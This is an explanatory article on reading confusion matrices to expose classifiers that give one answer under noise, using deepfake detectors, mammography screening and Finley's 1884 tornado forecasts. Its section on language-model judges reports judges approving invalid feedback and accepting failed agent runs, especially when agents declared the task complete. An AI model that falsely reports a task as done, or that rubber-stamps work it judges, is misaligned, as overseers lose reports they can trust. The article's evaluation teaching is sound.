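# Reading a confusion matrix to catch a classifier that gives one answer under noise

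## The four counts and the rates computed from them

A confusion matrix is a table that compares the labels a classifier gave with the correct labels. Researchers studying human hearing first used the idea to tally which sounds listeners mistook for one another. Frank Rosenblatt and other early machine-learning researchers borrowed it to compare how well people and machines recognised images. When a classifier has only two labels, the table has four cells, and the most common performance measures are fractions calculated from the four counts.

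Each fraction leaves out some of the information in the four counts. This matters for detectors, which are programs that look for something such as a forged photograph or a synthetic voice, because noisy input can make a detector give almost everything the same label. When this happens, some of the usual figures fall and others stay high, and the four counts show which ones and why.

### Scores, thresholds and the positive class

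A binary classifier sorts each input into one of two classes, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a fixed cut-off, the threshold. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter labels both as spam; at 0.95, it labels only the first as spam.

In this example, spam is the positive class, the one the filter is meant to find, and everything else is negative. "Positive" does not mean good, and for most detectors a positive is bad news. Raising the threshold generally leaves fewer positive labels, both correct and incorrect, and at a very high threshold almost every email is labeled legitimate. The same scores would therefore give different rates at different thresholds.

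The base rate is the share of all cases that are actually positive. The builders of a test set determine its base rate. Fakes make up 21% of the main set of clips (865 of 4,080) in *From Scores to Evidence* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic speech. They make up 68% of one test (7,672 of 11,307) in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026), where the fakes are real speech over a forged background sound. In use, the share may be much lower than either. *ASVspoof 5* (2024), which describes a public contest in detecting fake speech, assumes that real speech is far more common in practice.

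"Noise" here means damage to the input, such as hiss, heavy compression, or re-recording through a loudspeaker. The damage does not change the clip's true class, so a fake voice on a bad phone line is still fake. Machine-learning writers also use the word for mistakes in the labels, which is a separate problem. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023), the Indian edition of an international specification, covers correct labels under "ground truth" and input damage under "channel effects". Channel effects are traits of the data that come from how it was collected, including the equipment and the surroundings. If every cat photograph in a collection is high-resolution and every dog photograph is low-resolution, a classifier can learn to sort them by resolution instead of by animal.

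### The matrix

Suppose a detector looks for synthetic speech, with "fake" as the positive class and a high score indicating a fake. Its developers test it on 1,000 clean recordings, 500 fake and 500 real. It labels 450 of the fake recordings and 50 of the real ones as fake. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Labelled fake | Labelled real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly fake** | 450 true positives (TP) | 50 false negatives (FN) | 500 |
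| **Truly real** | 50 false positives (FP) | 450 true negatives (TN) | 500 |
| **Total** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The second word of each name gives the detector's label, and the first word shows whether that label was right. A false negative, also called a "miss" or "type II error", is a fake clip that the detector labelled negative (real). A false positive, also called a "false alarm" or "type I error", is a real clip that the detector labelled positive (fake).

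The developers fixed the row totals when they chose 500 clips of each kind, so they are the same for every detector. The column totals depend on the detector and would change if it labeled clips as fake more or less often.

### Seven measures

Seven measures follow from the four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Question | Clean audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR, recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of the fakes did the detector catch? | 450/500 = 90% |
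| False-negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | What share of the fakes did it miss? | 50/500 = 10% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of the real clips did it wrongly label fake? | 50/500 = 10% |
| True-negative rate (TNR, specificity) | TN / (FP + TN) | What share of the real clips did it rightly label real? | 450/500 = 90% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Of the clips it labelled fake, what share were fake? | 450/500 = 90% |
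| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all clips | What share of all its labels were right? | 900/1,000 = 90% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | How good are precision and recall taken together? | 900/1,000 = 90% |

Medical writers usually say "sensitivity" for the true-positive rate and "positive predictive value" for precision.

Each of the first four measures uses only one row of the matrix. TPR and FNR use only the fake clips, and since the detector either catches a fake or misses it, they add up to 100%. FPR and TNR use only the real clips and add up to 100% in the same way. The four rates therefore contain two independent facts, one about each class. A developer who reports only TPR and FNR reports the same fact twice and leaves out the real clips.

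Precision is computed from a column. Its denominator, the 500 clips the detector labelled fake, combines 450 fakes from the top row with 50 real clips from the bottom row. Accuracy uses all four cells, and F1 uses all but the true negatives. These three measures mix the rows, so they depend on how many clips of each class the developers put into the test as well as on how the detector classifies them. Adding another 500 real clips of the same quality would leave FPR at about 10% but lower precision.

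F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two numbers than their ordinary average is. A detector with a precision of 100% and a recall of 10% has an ordinary average of 55% but an F1 of 18%. The formula in the table gives the same result as the usual definition, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), with less arithmetic.

Precision is undefined when a detector labels nothing as fake, because it becomes zero divided by zero. F1 is also undefined when there are no true positives, false positives or false negatives, and *Metrics and scoring*, the guide to the software library scikit-learn, gives zero as the default value in that case. When a class is small, its rate is defined but can change sharply with a single error. One more miss lowers TPR by 0.2 percentage points if the test has 500 fakes, but by 50 points if it has two, which is why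 Google calls recall less meaningful when a test set holds only one or two positives.

Both error rates in the clean test are 10%, so the invented detector's equal error rate (EER) is also 10%. The EER, which papers on fake speech often report, is the error rate at the threshold where FPR and FNR are the same. An EER of 10% is realistic. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, tested three detectors on 164 sets of synthetic speech and nine kinds of real speech, and the average EERs were between 8% and 11%. The same detectors did far worse on the hardest synthesizers.

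### Two ways to misread a published matrix

The table's layout varies between sources. scikit-learn puts the true classes in rows, as above, and warns that other references may not. Google and the Bureau of Indian Standards put them in columns. A reader who assumes the wrong layout will swap false positives with false negatives, and therefore precision with recall.

One of scikit-learn's examples has eight cases: three true positives, two false negatives, one false positive and two true negatives. Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 3/4, or 75%. A reader who mixes up the rows and columns would get a recall of 75% and a precision of 60%. Accuracy and F1 wouldn't reveal the mistake, because swapping the false positives and false negatives changes neither.

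Specialists also mix up the cells. The survey *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues, 2025) defines the matrix with true classes in rows, but describes precision as the top-left cell divided by the sum of the first row, which is recall in that layout. It describes FPR as the upper-right cell divided by the total of the second column, which for the eight cases would give 2/4, or 50%, when the true FPR is 1/3. The survey's printed formulas are correct, so readers who use them instead of the descriptions of cell positions will get the right answers.

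The row and column totals usually show which axis holds the true classes. If a paper states how many fake and real clips were tested, those numbers should match the row totals when the rows are the true classes, and the column totals when the columns are. This check fails on the clean-audio matrix above because every total is 500 and the two kinds of error are equally common, so swapping the rows and columns leaves the matrix unchanged.

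The other trap, a serious one in research on fake speech, is the choice of positive class. Much of that field grew out of speaker verification, which uses a voice to confirm someone's identity and so looks for the genuine caller. Researchers call real speech "bona fide" and an attack with fake speech a "spoof". *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), the evaluation plan for an earlier round of the same contest, makes bona fide speech the positive class and asks for high scores to indicate it. *a-DCF* (2024), a paper on scoring such systems, notes in a footnote that this assignment is arbitrary and follows the custom of the literature. Outside speech research, *Hybrid Deepfake Detection Utilizing MLP and LSTM* (2023) also treats real faces as positive, so its false-positive rate is the share of deepfakes that passed as real.

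| What happened | If fake is positive | If real is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels a fake clip fake | true positive | true negative |
| Detector labels a fake clip real | false negative (miss) | false positive (false alarm) |
| Detector labels a real clip fake | false positive (false alarm) | false negative (miss) |
| Detector labels a real clip real | true negative | true positive |

Recent papers still differ on which class is positive. In October 2026, *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* took entirely real recordings as its target class. *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, from the same month, counted a synthetic clip that passed as real as a false negative, which makes fake the positive class. Kwok and colleagues also make fake the positive class, but their detectors give higher scores to real speech, so a "positive" in their paper is a clip that scores below the threshold. In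 a footnote, they translate the error names of two other papers, where "FA" means a false positive in one and a false negative in the other. But one of their own later formulas for a false-positive rate counts fake clips that score above the threshold, which are false negatives by their definitions.

Recall, precision and F1 depend on which class is called positive. In scikit-learn's eight cases, making the other class positive moves recall from 60% to 67%, precision from 75% to 50% and F1 from 67% to 57%, while accuracy stays at 62.5%. *From Scores to Evidence* reports the detection cost of one speech detector under both conventions. This cost is a weighted sum of the two error rates at the most favourable threshold, and lower is better. It is 0.91 with real speech as the target and 0.73 with fake speech as the target. The figures differ because the formula weights the two kinds of error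 unequally, and exchanging the classes changes which error carries the heavier weight.

To interpret a published rate, it helps to know which clips are in its denominator. If they are all fakes, the rate describes how the detector treats fakes, whatever the rate is called. On the clean-audio matrix, the choice of positive class doesn't change the true-positive rate, because the detector does equally well on both classes. But if noise led the detector to label every clip fake, the true-positive rate would be 100% with fake as the positive class and 0% with real.

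## Why a high true-positive rate proves nothing alone

Suppose the developers play the same 1,000 recordings through a loudspeaker in a noisy room, record them again, and run the detector on the new recordings without changing the threshold. The resulting counts, like those for the clean recordings, are hypothetical.

| | Labelled fake | Labelled real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly fake** | 490 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 500 |
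| **Truly real** | 460 false positives (FP) | 40 true negatives (TN) | 500 |
| **Total** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Under noise, the true-positive rate rises from 90% to 98%, but the true-negative rate falls from 90% to 8%. A developer who tracked only the true-positive rate would wrongly conclude that the detector works better on noisy audio than on clean audio.

### Columns first, then rows

The column totals are the quickest check. The detector flagged 500 clips as fake on clean audio and 950 on noisy audio, a predicted-positive rate of 95%. Only 500 of the test clips were fake, so the totals alone show that at least 450 of the flags are wrong. The 95% rate would not be a problem if 950 of the clips were fake.

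Comparing the two rows shows that, in noise, the detector flagged 98% of the fakes and 92% of the real clips, a gap of only six percentage points. On clean audio the gap was 80 points. Noise added 40 correct flags and 410 incorrect ones. Recall rose because the detector flagged nearly every clip, whatever the reason the noise shifted its scores.

### The missing premise

"It catches 98% of fakes, so it detects fakes" sounds like a single step, but it needs two premises:

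1. The detector labelled 98% of the fake clips fake.
2. A detector that labels 98% of fake clips fake can tell fake clips from real ones.
3. Therefore, this detector can tell fake clips from real ones.

The top row of the matrix establishes the opening premise, but the argument also relies on a false and usually unstated assumption that any detector with high recall can tell fake clips from real ones. A one-line program that prints "fake" without opening the audio file has a recall of 100%, yet it cannot tell any clip from any other. A recall of 98% is therefore also compatible with complete failure. The word "catches" obscures this because it suggests that something in the fakes triggered the label, while the count records only that fake clips received it.

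A detector can tell fakes from real clips if it flags 98% of the fakes and a much smaller share of the real clips. The bottom row of the matrix gives the share of real clips flagged, which is 92% in the noisy test. Recall is still useful because a low value would show that the detector misses many fakes, but a high value rules out only that fault.

### Youden's J and the likelihood ratio

Youden's J, one of two simple measures that compare the rows, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. William Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, and medical papers usually write it in the equivalent form of sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. According to *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty*, J is 1 for a test that is always right, 0 for a test with no diagnostic value, and negative for a test that misleads. The invented detector has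 a J of 0.80 on clean audio and 0.06 on noisy audio.

The likelihood ratio divides the same two rates instead of subtracting them. It is 90/10, or 9, on clean audio and 98/92, or about 1.07, under noise. A flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake (the number of fakes for each real clip) by this ratio.

To see why, take a batch with P fakes and N real clips, so that the odds are P/N before the detector runs. The detector flags P × TPR of the fakes and N × FPR of the real clips. Among the flagged clips the odds are therefore

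(P × TPR) / (N × FPR) = (P/N) × (TPR/FPR).

If the ratio is 1, the detector flags the same proportion of each class, so the flagged clips have the same mix as the original batch. The noisy detector comes close to this. Given 100 fakes and 900 real clips, it would flag 98 fakes and 828 real clips, which moves the odds that a clip is fake from 1:9 to about 1:8.4. On clean audio it would flag 90 of each, and the odds would be even.

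The noisy detector still provides some information. Of the 50 clips it labelled real, 40 were real, so that label shifts the odds noticeably, but the detector gives it to only 5% of the clips.

The little information that remains is enough to pass a formal test. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) gives doctors a rule of thumb that sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than 1, and a statistical test of whether J is reliably above zero. The noisy detector's rates add up to 1.06. With 500 clips in each class, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its J runs from 0.03 to 0.09, which excludes zero. With the same rates but only 50 clips in each class, the interval would include zero. Passing such a test shows that the label has some connection with the true class, but not that anyone should rely on the label.

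### Constant predictors, coin-flippers and low thresholds

A detector can flag a large share of its inputs for different reasons. The table compares the noisy detector with three other hypothetical classifiers, each tested on 500 fake and 500 real clips.

| Classifier | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | J | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant predictor (always "fake") | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1 |
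| Fair coin | 250 | 250 | 0 | 1 |
| Working classifier, low threshold | 490 | 150 | 0.68 | 3.3 |
| Noisy-audio detector | 490 | 460 | 0.06 | 1.07 |

The constant predictor leaves one column of its matrix empty, while the coin fills both columns equally. Both ignore their input and have a J of 0, so you can't distinguish them by J alone. You can by their predicted-positive rates, which are 100% for the constant predictor and 50% for the coin. A coin weighted to give "fake" 95% of the time would flag about 475 clips in each row, which differs from the noisy detector by only 15 clips per row.

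The working classifier with a low threshold has the same top row as the noisy detector, 490 hits and 10 misses, so no measure computed from the fakes alone could separate them. The working classifier flags 64% of all clips, which is more than it should, but its flag still more than triples the odds that a clip is fake.

Real tests can fall in between. Silveira and colleagues quote figures for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer at several cut-offs. At 4.1 nanograms per millilitre, the test is positive for 20.5% of men with cancer and 6.2% of men without it. At 1.1, it is positive for 83.4% and 61.1%. Lowering the cut-off quadruples recall and raises J from 0.14 to 0.22, but it cuts the likelihood ratio from 3.3 to 1.4. If a man's chance of cancer was 50% before the test, a positive result raises it to 77% at the higher cut-off and 58% at the lower one. The lower cut-off does distinguish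 men with cancer from men without it, but only weakly.

A matrix records labels and not scores, so it cannot show whether moving the noisy detector's threshold would restore its performance.

### The mirror case

A detector can also fail by labelling nearly everything negative. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images on 20,000 text-heavy pictures, such as screenshots, news pages and photographed documents. Half were real and half AI-generated. It reports accuracy separately for the fakes (the TPR) and the real images (the TNR).

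They also give both rates for one detector, DFFreq, after damaging the images. DFFreq looks for traces of image generation in an image's frequency content, meaning its pattern of fine and coarse detail. Gaussian noise is random speckle, and moiré is the rippled pattern that appears when someone photographs a screen.

| Images given to DFFreq | TPR (fakes) | TNR (real images) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
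| Undamaged | 32.5% | 99.6% | 0.32 |
| JPEG compression | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0 |
| Gaussian noise | 99.6% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| Screenshot moiré | 90.3% | 19.3% | 0.10 |

DFFreq labelled every compressed image "real" and almost every speckled image "fake". Its true-negative rate alone would make it look perfect on compressed images, and its true-positive rate alone would make it look almost perfect on speckled ones. Overall accuracy was 50.0% on compressed images and 50.4% on speckled ones, so it would not have shown that the two failures were opposites.

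Zhang and colleagues call this "threshold collapse", but the per-class rates alone can't confirm that diagnosis. They also tested two other detectors, GAPL and SPAI, on damaged images, but published only overall accuracy for them. GAPL fell from 79.3% to 51.9% under Gaussian noise. On a balanced test, a constant predictor and a random guesser would both score about 50%, so the published figure doesn't show which one GAPL came to resemble.

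Some detectors labelled most images "real" even when the images were undamaged. CNNDetection labelled 98.4% of the real images correctly but caught only 10.1% of the fakes, for a J of 0.085. Its rare "fake" labels were informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 6. For a detector that labels most images "real", the ratio to examine is that of the negative label, which is the false-negative rate divided by the true-negative rate. CNNDetection also labelled 89.9% of the fakes "real", which makes this ratio 0.91, so a "real" label hardly changed the odds.

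AIDE, another detector in the study, flagged 42.3% of the real images and 6.8% of the fakes, so its J was −0.355. A flag from AIDE was therefore evidence that the image was real. This is a different fault from giving one answer, because AIDE used both labels and flagged the wrong class more often.

### More than two classes

When a classifier chooses among many classes, the same failure appears as one crowded column in the matrix. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) tested three image-recognition networks on photographs from 16 equally common categories, so each category should receive about 6% of the answers. At a fairly high level of noise, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92.3% of the images and GoogLeNet for 85.7%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. The human volunteers still spread their answers across the categories.

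With still more noise, AlexNet and GoogLeNet almost always answered "bottle". Their recall for bottles must have been close to 100%, although they could no longer recognise a bottle or anything else. Geirhos and colleagues put the responses in rows, so in their matrices the crowded line is a row instead of a column.

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, found the same pattern in a separate experiment with blur and noise. At high levels of distortion, a network trained only on clean images tended to predict a single class whatever the picture was.

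*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) analysed 1,650 matrices from people and networks that sorted images into 16 categories under 12 kinds of alteration. The networks' errors were concentrated in about five classes on average, rather than one, and the most favoured class changed with the kind of alteration. Complete collapse was rare, and the study excluded only 40 matrices for having nearly all their responses in one class. But its criterion was very strict. A matrix could qualify if the most common answer took more than 99.9% of responses, averaged over the true classes, so AlexNet's 92.3% would not have counted.

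The favoured class can therefore differ between networks and between kinds of damage, as it did for DFFreq, so the column totals for one kind of damage don't show which class a network favours under another.

### Screening programmes accept false alarms

A defender of the noisy detector might reply that many false positives are acceptable if it catches nearly every fake. Medical screening works on this principle because a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up examination. J doesn't reflect this difference, since it weights both errors equally.

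Mammography shows that a test can catch most cancers even when most of its flags are false alarms. *Performance measures of 8,169,869 examinations in the National Breast Cancer Screening Program* (Yao, Vy and colleagues, 2023) reports all four counts for Taiwan's programme from 2010 on: 22,356 true positives, 4,209 false negatives, 404,000 false positives and 4,679,220 true negatives. About 95% of the flags were false alarms. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) covers 40,829 individual readings of mammograms in the Netherlands, where radiologists recall far fewer women. The radiologists flagged 921 of these readings, which included 236 of the 315 cancers.

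| | Positive before any flag | Positive among those flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, Taiwan | 0.5% | 5.2% | 10.6 |
| Mammography, Netherlands | 0.8% | 25.6% | 44 |
| Fake-speech detector, clean audio | 50% | 90% | 9 |
| Fake-speech detector, noisy audio | 50% | 51.6% | 1.07 |

A flag from the noisy speech detector is right about ten times as often as a flag in the Taiwanese programme, but it is still nearly worthless because half of all the clips were fake. The Taiwanese flag multiplies the odds of cancer by more than ten, and the programme clears over 90% of women without cancer. The multiplier depends on how long researchers wait for missed cancers to appear. Yao and colleagues counted cancers found within a year. With two years of follow-up, as in the Dutch study, the Taiwanese multiplier is about 9.

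In the Dutch study, Van der Waal and colleagues also predicted the effect of a more cautious setting that flagged an extra 1% of examinations. They based the prediction on radiologists' scores of how suspicious each mammogram looked. Per 1,000 examinations, there would be ten more flags and 0.29 more cancers found, so about 3% of the extra flags would be correct. Only 0.2% of the readings that the radiologists had not flagged involved cancer, so the extra flags would go disproportionately to women who had it.

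The speech detector fails this check on noisy audio. It flagged 450 more clips than it had on clean audio and caught 40 more fakes, so 9% of the additional flags were correct. Of the 500 clips it had labelled real on clean audio, 10% were fake. Keeping the clean-audio labels and flagging 450 of those 500 clips at random would have caught slightly more fakes on average.

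## How accuracy depends on the mix of classes

Accuracy, unlike recall, uses both rows of the confusion matrix. The hypothetical speech detector labels 530 of 1,000 noisy recordings correctly, an accuracy of 53%. That figure depends on the developers testing equal numbers of fake and real clips. With another mix, the same detector could score anything from 8% to 98%.

### A weighted average of two rates

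Let π be the base rate, here the share of clips that are fake. Out of n clips, nπ are fake, and the detector labels nπ × TPR of them correctly. The other n(1 − π) clips are real, and it labels n(1 − π) × TNR of those correctly. Adding the two and dividing by n gives

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR.

Accuracy is an average of the true-positive rate (TPR) and the true-negative rate (TNR), weighted by each class's share of the test set. Whoever builds the test set chooses those weights. If a fraction π of the files are fake, a classifier that always answers "fake" has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so its accuracy is π. One that always answers "real" has an accuracy of 1 − π. A classifier can therefore reach the higher of these two accuracies without examining any files.

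| Share of fakes | Detector, clean audio (TPR 90%, TNR 90%) | Detector, noisy audio (TPR 98%, TNR 8%) | Always "fake" | Always "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 12.5% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| 79% | 90% | 79.1% | 79% | 21% |
| 95% | 90% | 93.5% | 95% | 5% |

These figures assume that only the numbers of fake and real clips change, and that the clips themselves are as hard as before.

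The formula is equivalent to TNR + π × (TPR − TNR). On clean audio the two rates are equal, so the mix of classes doesn't affect accuracy. Under noise they are 90 points apart, so each extra percentage point of fakes adds 0.9 points of accuracy. Accuracy under noise exceeds clean accuracy when more than about 91% of the test set is fake, the point where 8 + 90π = 90. On a test set with 95% fakes, accuracy would rise from 90% to 93.5% under noise, while J would fall from 0.80 to 0.06.

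When 95% of the clips are fake, a program that always answers "fake" is more accurate than the detector, even on clean audio. The two disagree only on the clips the detector labels "real", so the detector is more accurate only if more than half of those labels are correct. Similarly, it is more accurate than a program that always answers "real" only if more than half of its "fake" labels are correct. On clean audio, the detector meets both conditions when between 10% and 90% of the clips are fake. Under noise, that range narrows to between about 48% and 80%, which is why the detector and the program that always answers "fake" are almost equally accurate when 79% of the clips are fake.

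A useful test can easily be less accurate than giving everyone the same answer. Taiwan's mammography programme had an accuracy of 92.0%, calculated from its four counts, while clearing every woman without looking at any images would have scored 99.5%. The programme scored lower because only about 5% of its flags were correct.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Scientists were arguing about this problem in 1884. That spring, Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions would be favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He published the results in July, and most of his percentages of correct forecasts were above 95%.

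*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), a history of the dispute, pools Finley's results into a confusion matrix, which Finley himself did not print. The matrix is shown here with the true classes in rows.

| | Forecast "tornado" | Forecast "no tornado" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado occurred** | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| **No tornado occurred** | 72 | 2,680 | 2,752 |
| **Total** | 100 | 2,703 | 2,803 |

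The cells match the sums of Finley's four batches of forecasts, which Murphy reprints after correcting an apparent misprint in one total. Accuracy was 2,708/2,803, or 96.6%.

A month after Finley's article, the journal *Science* printed a letter signed only "G". Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, quotes its main point, that an "ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. In September the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert made the same objection at greater length. On Finley's pooled counts, forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times out of 2,803, or 98.2%.

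The difference comes entirely from Finley's 100 tornado forecasts. Changing them all to "no tornado" would have made 28 correct forecasts wrong and 72 wrong forecasts correct, a net gain of 44.

Gilbert wrote that the uniform forecast beat Finley's in each of the published periods (transcribed in Halbert, 2021, *Library Series*). This was a slight overstatement, since in the counts Murphy reprints it did so in three of the four batches. The exception was the eight-hour forecasts for May, where Finley scored 98.6% and "no tornado" would have scored 97.5%. That was the only batch in which more than half of Finley's tornado forecasts were right (eight of ten).

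Gilbert also wrote that Finley's work showed encouraging progress, and the matrix supports this. A tornado followed 28% of the "tornado" forecasts but only 0.9% of the "no tornado" forecasts. Finley caught 55% of the tornadoes and gave false alarms on 2.6% of the other occasions. The ratio of these two rates, the likelihood ratio, is 21, so a "tornado" forecast raised the odds of a tornado from about 1:54 to about 1:2.6.

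CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather-research centre, calculates an odds ratio of 45. This means the odds of a tornado were 45 times as high after a "tornado" forecast as after a "no tornado" forecast. The page misreads the ratio as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit, but 72 of the 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms.

### The replies to Finley

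Gilbert proposed two replacements for accuracy. One divides the hits by all occasions on which a tornado either occurred or was forecast, which gives 28/123, or 0.228, for Finley's forecasts. Like F1, this ratio leaves out the correct negatives, so Finley's 2,680 of them no longer dominate the score. One weakness, which Gilbert recognised, is that the ratio tends to be higher for common events than for rare ones. A classifier that always answers "positive" would score the base rate on it, as it does on accuracy.

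Gilbert's other measure removes the hits expected by chance. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times, and tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, so 100 random tornado forecasts would have produced about 1.8 hits on average. Subtracting 1.8 from the top and bottom of the ratio lowers it to 0.216. Always forecasting a tornado scores zero on this measure, as does never forecasting one.

In November the logician Charles Sanders Peirce offered a different solution in *Science*. He imagined that an infallible witness answers a share i of the questions and an ignorant one answers the rest. The ignorant witness says "tornado" a fixed share j of the time, whatever the weather. When a tornado is coming, the two together say "tornado" with frequency i + (1 − i)j. When none is coming, only the ignorant witness says it, with frequency (1 − i)j. The first frequency is the true-positive rate and the second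 is the false-positive rate, so

TPR − FPR = i.

Peirce's measure is the same as Youden's J, as Beh points out. It is 0.549 − 0.026, or 0.523, for Finley and zero for someone who never forecasts a tornado, so it reverses the ranking that accuracy gives.

Peirce's two witnesses also describe the noisy speech detector well. Its rates match those of a team in which an infallible listener labels 6% of the clips and someone who answers "fake" 98% of the time without listening labels the other 94%. The comparison applies only to the rates, because the matrix doesn't show how the detector arrives at its labels.

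In 1888, Myrick Doolittle, a mathematician who joined the dispute, denied that anything valuable could come from averaging the success rates of "heterogeneous classes of predictions" (quoted in Murphy). Accuracy is such an average. Finley's "tornado" forecasts were right 28% of the time and his "no tornado" forecasts 99.1% of the time, and 96% of all his forecasts were "no tornado", which was easy to get right.

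Hazen argued in *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887) that some correct "no tornado" forecasts deserved credit. Tornadoes are likely on perhaps 50 days a year, he wrote, and on such a day it takes knowledge to warn one district and clear the one next to it. If a forecaster loses a full point for missing a tornado in the neighboring district, correctly ruling one out there should earn nearly as much. Hazen's argument is partly about which cases belong in the test. A test limited to dangerous days would contain a larger share of tornadoes, so always answering "no tornado" would score lower on it.

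Flattering accuracy figures still appeared after the criticism. In May 1886, the New Zealand Times' *Predicting Tornadoes* reported that 3,201 of 3,228 "predictions of tornadoes" made in 1884 had come true, or 99.2%. It also reported that 18 of 38 forecasts of a tornado in April and June of that year had been correct. Most of the 3,228 were presumably forecasts of no tornado.

### Language models as judges

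Developers now use language models to grade the output of other language models. A grader that approves nearly everything can look accurate for the same reason that the answer "never" did in 1884. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested this on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback to help the students fix them, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. "Valid" is the positive class, so a false positive is invalid feedback that a judge approved.

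Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the 14 models and found 453 of 5,973 items invalid, which Jain and colleagues report as about 7.5%. By these labels, the judges usually approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Nobody had degraded the inputs, so a classifier can strongly favour one answer even without added noise.

Gemini 2.5-Pro was the best of the 14 judges at rejecting bad feedback, with a TNR of 53.5%, and the worst at approving good feedback, with a TPR of 83.8%. The table compares it with a hypothetical judge at the edge of the usual range and a program that approves everything. The accuracies are calculated from the formula, with 7.5% of the items invalid.

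| Judge | TPR | TNR | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "valid" | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 0 |
| Edge of the usual range | 96% | 25% | 91% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5-Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 82% | 0.37 |

Accuracy ranks the three classifiers in the opposite order from J. Because so little of the feedback is invalid, raising TPR by one percentage point adds as much accuracy as raising TNR by 12 points. A judge that rejects 25% of the invalid feedback would need to approve about 98% of the valid feedback to match the accuracy of the program that approves everything without reading it. Jain and colleagues warn that high overall accuracy often hides a low TNR.

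A judge's accuracy also depends on which model's feedback it grades. The experts found 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback valid and 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback would be about 86% accurate on GPT-4's feedback and 93% accurate on Claude's, only because more of Claude's feedback is valid. This assumes that the judge's two rates are the same for both models. Jain and colleagues make the same assumption in their method for correcting a judge's results, and call it a strong one.

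Their study covers a single task and models that newer ones have replaced. But Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, found the same leniency in a different setting. They asked 27 models to judge 1,019 runs by computer-using agents, which are AI systems that operate websites, phone apps and desktop software. Human annotators had labelled 43% of the runs successes and 57% failures. The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, and they were especially likely to accept a failed run if the agent had declared the task complete.

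With this mix, leniency lowers accuracy. Approving every run would score only 43%. A judge with the feedback study's rates of 96% and 25% would score about 56%, slightly below the 57% for rejecting every run. On a harder subset of 284 runs, Sun and colleagues report an average accuracy of 52%, with the best judge below 70%.

### Balancing the test set

One could defend accuracy by attributing its misleading scores to imbalanced test sets. If half the cases are positive, both constant predictions score 50%, and accuracy becomes (TPR + TNR)/2, which equals (1 + J)/2. The noisy speech detector's 53% is then only 3 points above a constant prediction. Among the feedback judges, Gemini 2.5-Pro would score 69%, the judge at the edge of the usual range 60.5%, and the program that approves everything 50%. J ranks them in the same order.

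Averaging the two per-class rates gives the same result without discarding data. This average, called balanced accuracy, doesn't depend on the mix of classes in the test set. The rarer class still limits how precisely it can be estimated, because reweighting the 453 invalid items adds no evidence about how judges treat invalid feedback.

Balancing the classes exposes a constant predictor but doesn't show which class it gets wrong. A detector with a TPR of 98% and a TNR of 8% scores 53%, as does one with those rates reversed or one that classifies 53% of each class correctly. The image detector DFFreq failed in opposite ways on compressed and speckled images, but scored about 50% on both. A developer would need to know which kind of failure had occurred before trying to repair the detector.

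A balanced score also doesn't predict performance in use. If only 5% of clips were fake, the noisy detector would be right 12.5% of the time, not 53%.

### When accuracy is the right measure

A stronger argument for accuracy is based on how the labels are used. If someone acts on every label, each kind of mistake does some harm, and the best classifier is the one that does the least harm in total. When a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the total harm is proportional to the number of errors, so the most accurate classifier is also the best. For test accuracy to identify that classifier, the test set must have the same mix of classes as the cases in use.

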